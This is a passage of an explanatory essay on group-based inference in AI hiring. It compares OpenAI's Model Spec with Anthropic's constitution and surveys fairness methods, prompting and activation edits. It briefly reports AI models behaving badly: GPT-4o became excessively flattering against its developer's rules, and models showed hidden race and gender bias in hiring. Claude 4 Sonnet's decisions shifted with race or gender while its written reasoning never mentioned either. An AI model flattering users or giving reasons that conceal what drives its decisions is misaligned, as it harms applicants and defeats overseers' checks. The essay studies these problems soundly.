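- The manager asks for the average performance of each group in the firm's records. This resembles the question about SAT scores, so the model should answer. With those averages and the reliability of the test, the manager can work out the estimates of 65 and 60 herself, using Phelps's formula.
- The manager asks how well one applicant is likely to perform, given her score and group. The answer is a statistical estimate, but the manager wants it for a hiring decision. The rule seems to exclude it here, although a researcher could ask for the same number without making a decision about anyone.
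- The manager deletes the group label and asks for a ranking based on everything else, including postcodes. The rule mentions demographic details and protected traits but not proxies for them.
- The groups are people born in spring and people born in autumn. Season of birth isn't usually a protected trait, but it could count as a demographic detail.

The rule forbids the model to rank applicants by race, even on accurate evidence, which settles the simplest version of the case. It doesn't stop the firm from getting the facts it needs to make the same inference. This division fits the earlier advice to keep estimates accurate and change the decisions instead, but it protects applicants only if the manager doesn't make the inference herself.

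OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it did so because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to affected people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms. The applicants' interests and the norms of fair hiring are therefore part of what OpenAI says it intends, even if the firm never mentions them.

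The revision doesn't give the model authority to judge the firm's policies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. He also reports that the stated purpose of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law. This strengthens the case against a deduction by race or sex in the United States but has little bearing on groups that the law doesn't protect.

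According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and can raise them. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same applies to instructions from businesses and OpenAI. In the firm's case, the model could show the director that dropping the label would lower the average skill of hires by 0.4 points and raise group B's share of hires from 14% to 30%. It should then let her choose within the limits of the root-level rules, instead of assuming that she would drop the label if she thought about it.

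### What Anthropic says it intends

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions from an "operator", a business that builds on the model, somewhat like those of a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow them if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, but give the operator less benefit of the doubt when the instructions could do more harm.

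The constitution lists illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics among the things an operator can't have Claude do to *users*. If applicants talk to an interviewing system built on Claude, they are users, and the firm can't have Claude illegally mark them down for their race. But if a manager uploads a file of applications, the manager is the user and the applicants are third parties, so that protection doesn't directly apply to them.

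Claude would have to rely on more general guidance. The constitution lists fairness, justice and equality among the many values Claude should weigh, and Claude is also meant to consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position. Such a professional follows the relevant laws and doesn't harm third parties on an employer's behalf, so the document is hard to read as permitting a deduction by race at an American firm. If the groups are instead people born in spring and people born in autumn, the answer depends on Claude's judgement, and careful readers could disagree about it.

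Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not tell even white lies, and should state clear empirical findings plainly even when they are unwelcome. A manager who asks for the average performance of each group should therefore get an accurate answer, as under OpenAI's rule. The constitution doesn't explicitly settle whether Claude should apply the inference to individual applicants at an operator's request, unless the applicants are users or the use is illegal. Like the Spec's rule on fairness, it also doesn't specify how much group information Claude may pick up from other facts in an application.

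Neither company's models reliably do what its document describes. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between models and their developers' published specifications, and cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's rules. In hiring, the post-trained models in an audit described earlier favoured women over otherwise identical men. A rule against preference by protected traits forbids that too, whether or not the preference reflects a belief about how well women do the job.

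## How can the intended behaviour be specified?

The firm's ranking model can't read a document like OpenAI's Model Spec. If the director decides that equal scores should count equally, her engineers have to build that into how they collect the data, train the model or use its predictions. Engineers can also give a language model written instructions, but it doesn't always follow them.

### Changing the decision, not the estimate

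*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that a preference for fairness should not change how a decision-maker makes predictions. On this view, the firm should train its model on everything that improves accuracy, including group membership, and express its preferences in the rule that turns estimates into job offers, for example by setting a lower cutoff for group B.

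In the first textbook case, with groups of equal size, the firm hires 29% of all applicants if it takes everyone with an estimate above 60. To hire 29% of each group instead, it would set the cutoff at about 64 for group A and 54 for group B. The average skill of its hires would fall from 65.3 to 63.4. The director can see this drop and choose cutoffs in between, without anyone retraining the model.

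The label can be worth keeping even when the aim is to help group B, because it can help the model identify the strongest members of a group. In the earlier example of anonymous résumés, a year out of work justified a deduction of only 4 points for minority candidates, but the best deduction without names was 8.8. Suppose a minority candidate with such a gap otherwise looks 6 points better than a minority candidate without one. A model with the label correctly ranks her 2 points higher, while a model without it ranks her 2.8 points lower. However many minority candidates the firm decides to hire, it will choose better ones if it has the label. Kleinberg and colleagues report a similar gain in an empirical example about college admissions, where including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

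There is no such gain if the label only shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. In the first textbook case, the model ranks the members of each group by their scores with or without the label, so separate cutoffs for each group would select the same people either way.

The law is a bigger obstacle, since Title VII bars American employers from using separate test cutoffs for different races or sexes. Universities had more freedom when Kleinberg and colleagues wrote, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*.

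### Averaging out the label

Deleting the label is legally safer, but other inputs can then act as proxies for it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the example of a promotion model that doesn't use sex as an input but penalises employees who take more paternity leave. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes training the model with the label, so that other inputs don't become proxies for it, and then giving everyone the label's average value when making predictions.

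In the first textbook case, the trained model adds half the test score to half the group mean. Half the group mean is 30 points for group A and 25 for group B. If both groups instead get the average of those two amounts, 27.5, both applicants who scored 70 get 35 + 27.5 = 62.5.

| Model | Weight on the score | Prediction for A, score 70 | Prediction for B, score 70 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
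| Score and label | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| Score only | 0.556 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 55.6 |
| Trained with the label, then averaged | 0.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 56.25 |

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, use a standard econometric formula to calculate how much extra weight an input gains when engineers delete the label. For the test score, the extra weight is the label's effect on the prediction (5 points) multiplied by how much one more point on the test raises the chance of being from group A (about 1.1 percentage points in a linear regression), which gives 0.056. Averaging removes this extra weight but makes the predictions 2.5 points too low on average for group A and 2.5 too high for group B. This adds 2.5², or 6.25, to the mean squared error of 50.

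Insurance researchers use the same calculation. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a "discrimination-free price", which Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022. The insurer works out what a customer would pay as a member of each group, then averages those prices, usually weighting them by each group's share of all customers. A model without the group label in effect weights them by each group's share of customers with the same characteristics.

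*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another way to limit a group's influence on a price, which is to make the premium rise faster with a customer's riskiness. In the paper's example, the premium for the riskiest customers exceeds even the best estimate for men, the riskier group.

In the table, averaging changes the predictions but not who gets hired, because the firm would rank everyone by score either way. Averaging can change who gets hired when the application form contains proxies. With the 101 yes-or-no items from the earlier example, a model trained without the label can predict almost everyone's group, so most applicants who score 70 again get estimates close to 65 or 60. If the engineers train with the label, the items get no weight, because they contain no further information about skill. Averaging then gives every applicant who scores 70 an estimate of 62.5. The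 firm in effect hires by test score alone, which more than doubles group B's share of hires.

The effect was much smaller when Yang and Dobbie tried the method on real data. They used records of 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City courts had released before trial, and predicted who would fail to appear in court. They then simulated releasing the half with the lowest predicted risk. Black defendants made up 63.6% of those released when the model used race, 69.5% when it left race out, and 70.4% when it averaged race out. Most of the increase therefore came from leaving race out, and averaging added less than a percentage point, or roughly 3,500 more Black defendants released over five years. The other inputs, such as age, charges and previous convictions, apparently weren't strong proxies for race once the model had combined them. Both changes made the predictions less accurate.

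Averaging fails when the label was correcting an error in another input. In the earlier example where references for group B are 10 points too low, the right prediction from a reference of 60 is 60 for group A and 65 for group B. Averaging predicts 62.5 for both and underrates group B by 2.5 points on average, slightly more than the 2.2 points from deleting the label.

Yang and Dobbie also propose training a formula on white people only and applying it to everyone, partly because biased policing may distort the link between Black defendants' records and their future behaviour. But a Black defendant's own record still goes into the formula, so if the police have inflated it, the predicted risk will be too high. With the biased references, using group A's formula for everyone would underrate group B by 5 points.

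It is also unclear whether a court would accept a model that used race in training. Yang and Dobbie argue that it should, because the model uses race only to ensure that race makes no difference to anyone's prediction, and courts already allow the census to collect such data. Prince and Schwarcz, in an *Iowa Law Review* article, include such models among their remedies for proxy discrimination, but acknowledge that the process itself is in a sense explicitly discriminatory. Yang and Dobbie wrote before the 2023 ruling on admissions, and about the constitutional limits on governments. A private employer would also have to satisfy Title VII. But *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out that bias is harder to detect without group data.

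### Deciding which effects of group may count

Another approach starts from how group membership affects a person's record. *Counterfactual fairness* requires the model to give someone the same prediction she would have received if she had belonged to the other group.

Suppose unequal schooling explains the whole 10-point gap in average skill. An applicant from group B who scored 70 would have scored 80 if she had been in group A, so the model must treat her like a group A applicant who scored 80. Each extra point on the test adds half a point to the estimate of skill, so her estimate is 5 points higher than that of a group A applicant who scored 70. The accurate model puts her 5 points lower than that applicant, and averaging gives them the same estimate.

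A director may think this goes too far, because the firm needs skilled staff regardless of why some applicants lack skill. *Path-specific* fairness lets her choose which effects of group may influence the prediction. She could allow differences that come through actual skill but forbid the model to use the label directly, so that applicants with equal scores get equal predictions. With the biased references, she could allow the effect of skill on a reference but not the effect of a referee's prejudice. The engineers would then add 10 points to every group B reference, and a reference of 60 would again lead to the correct prediction of 65, which averaging doesn't give.

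*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) applies the same idea to proxies. Its method ensures that a chosen proxy has no overall effect on the prediction, though the protected characteristic may still influence the prediction in other ways. Suppose living in a certain postcode makes people miss two more shifts a month because the buses are bad, and the model deducts one point for each missed shift. Ignoring the postcode would leave this two-point deduction in place, so the model has to use the postcode and add two points back for everyone who lives there.

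These methods require someone to know what causes what, which the firm's records don't show. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a blog post, explains that path-specific methods assume a known diagram of causes and a prior decision about which effects are fair. It also repeats an objection that treating race as skin colour alone misrepresents a social category. A researcher can change only the name on a résumé, but it isn't clear whether a Black applicant would have had the same parents, neighbourhood, school or grades if she had been white. It is similarly unclear what career a woman would have had as a man. Two engineers who answer these questions differently can build different models and both call the result counterfactually fair.

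### Getting better evidence

The firm can avoid some of these choices by learning more about each applicant. If it gives everyone k tests of the same quality, the accurate estimates for two people with the same average score, one from each group, differ by 10/(k + 1) points. A director who would tolerate a gap of at most half a point needs 19 tests, which few applicants would sit through, so a single better test may be more practical.

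In the second textbook case, the groups have the same average skill, but the test is noisier for group B. Giving each applicant from group B three tests would provide evidence as reliable as one test for group A, so the group label would no longer improve predictions. But applicants from group B would have to do three times as much work to be considered. If the groups were races or sexes, this would also be unequal treatment under American law. A test that is equally precise for both groups would avoid both problems, though a firm may not know how to design one.

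If the firm has hired too few people from a group to learn what their scores mean, better tests don't help, and it needs to hire, or at least interview, some applicants whom its current model ranks low. One way is to add a bonus to each estimate, with larger bonuses for more uncertain estimates. In an earlier example, the firm had two ratings from group B, averaging 50, although the group's true average was 60. Suppose it also has 50 ratings from group A, averaging 60, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average is 7.1 for group B and 1.4 for group A. If the bonus is twice the standard error, the estimate rises to 64.1 for group B and 62.8 for group A. The firm therefore hires from group B again. The new ratings can correct its underestimate, and the bonus shrinks as they accumulate.

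In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested such a rule on data from a Fortune 500 company that was choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the company's recruiters with two models that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. One model chose the applicants with the highest predictions, while the other added a bonus for uncertainty.

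| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without a bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models were better than the recruiters at finding people whom the company would hire. The model with an exploration bonus led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the model without one, but the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those it selected was almost six times as high, without a quota. Even when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the models, exploration led to higher shares of Black, Hispanic and female interviewees than the recruiters' choices did.

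The hiring figures are estimates, because nobody knows whether the applicants the company never interviewed would have been hired. Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from those of similar applicants who did get interviews. This is reasonable because recruiters had largely the same résumé information as the models, and two other methods also gave results in the models' favour. A more serious limitation is that the models predicted the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased. Job ratings and promotions for a small subset of workers suggest that the people the models chose didn't perform worse.

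Exploration corrects beliefs that rest on too little data, so it does little to change an inference that is already well supported. In the earlier example, employers rightly expect most group B applicants with unclear test results to be unqualified, and an employer who hired some of them would only confirm that belief.

### Telling a language model what to do

If the firm uses a general-purpose language model, the director can say what she wants in plain words. She can tell it "do not lower your estimate of an applicant because of how other people in her group performed", which rules out that inference but still lets the model correct a biased reference or point out that a postcode is standing in for race. "Ignore the applicant's group" seems the obvious instruction, but taken literally it would prevent the model from doing either.

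Such instructions also backfired in the studies described earlier. They made one model discard more of what people reported and made others deny real differences between groups.

A factual question needs different behaviour from a decision because the answer has a different use. If the director asks how the two groups' average ratings compare, a false "no difference" could prevent her from noticing a biased test or a problem with training. If she asks which of two people to hire, the same average would count against an individual it may not describe. An instruction therefore has to specify the purpose. It could require the model to report group averages accurately when asked, but to assess a particular applicant only on evidence about that applicant, and to recommend another test if that evidence is insufficient. The rule for assessing applicants would also apply to a request for one applicant's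 expected performance given her group, because that is an assessment of a particular person. A hospital would need a different instruction, since a doctor may want the model to take a patient's sex into account.

Examples can make such a rule clearer, especially pairs that use the same group averages in a factual question and in a hiring decision. If the examples include only decisions, a model might learn that groups never differ. Models also don't always learn the right lesson from examples. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, 80 example patients in the prompt didn't lead the models to weight group-linked numbers correctly, but those examples showed outcomes rather than the behaviour the researchers wanted.

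A developer can use post-training to build the behaviour into the model, so that it doesn't depend on every firm writing a good prompt. For example, they could reward the model for giving the same rating to two applications that differ only in the name. But the model might learn to do this only when two applications are otherwise identical, which real ones never are. Post-training can also have unintended effects. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared models before and after post-training and found that the advantages for women and Black candidates grew along with the weight on qualifications.

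### When the prompt looks like a real job

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how effectively written instructions prevent bias in hiring decisions. They gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

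With simple prompts, the instructions kept the racial gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

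Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. None of the model's written reasoning mentioned race or gender, so a firm that checks only whether the stated reasons sound fair would miss the bias.

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models internally. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran a model on a separate set of invented cases and subtracted its average activations for one group from those for the other. This gave them a direction along which activations tend to differ by group. Suppose the values along this direction average 3 for Black candidates and −1 for white candidates. The edit sets every candidate's value to the midpoint, 1, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer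 of the model while it read the résumés.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using other cases. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, three models lost about a point or less, and the smallest lost 3.7 points.

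The tests covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and the prompts usually lacked a full job description. The models are also old now. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant group differences in newer models, though they tested them with only a few basic profiles. A firm can make this edit only if it has access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models such as GPT-4o don't have.

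The edit is also closer to "ignore the group" than to "do not draw this inference". It removes much of the information a model would need to correct a biased reference. Karvonen and Marks aimed to change decisions without erasing everything the models know about groups, but a broad exam such as MMLU doesn't show whether an edited model can still answer questions about group differences accurately. A firm could turn the edit on for ranking applicants and off for factual questions, but it would then need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of request apart.
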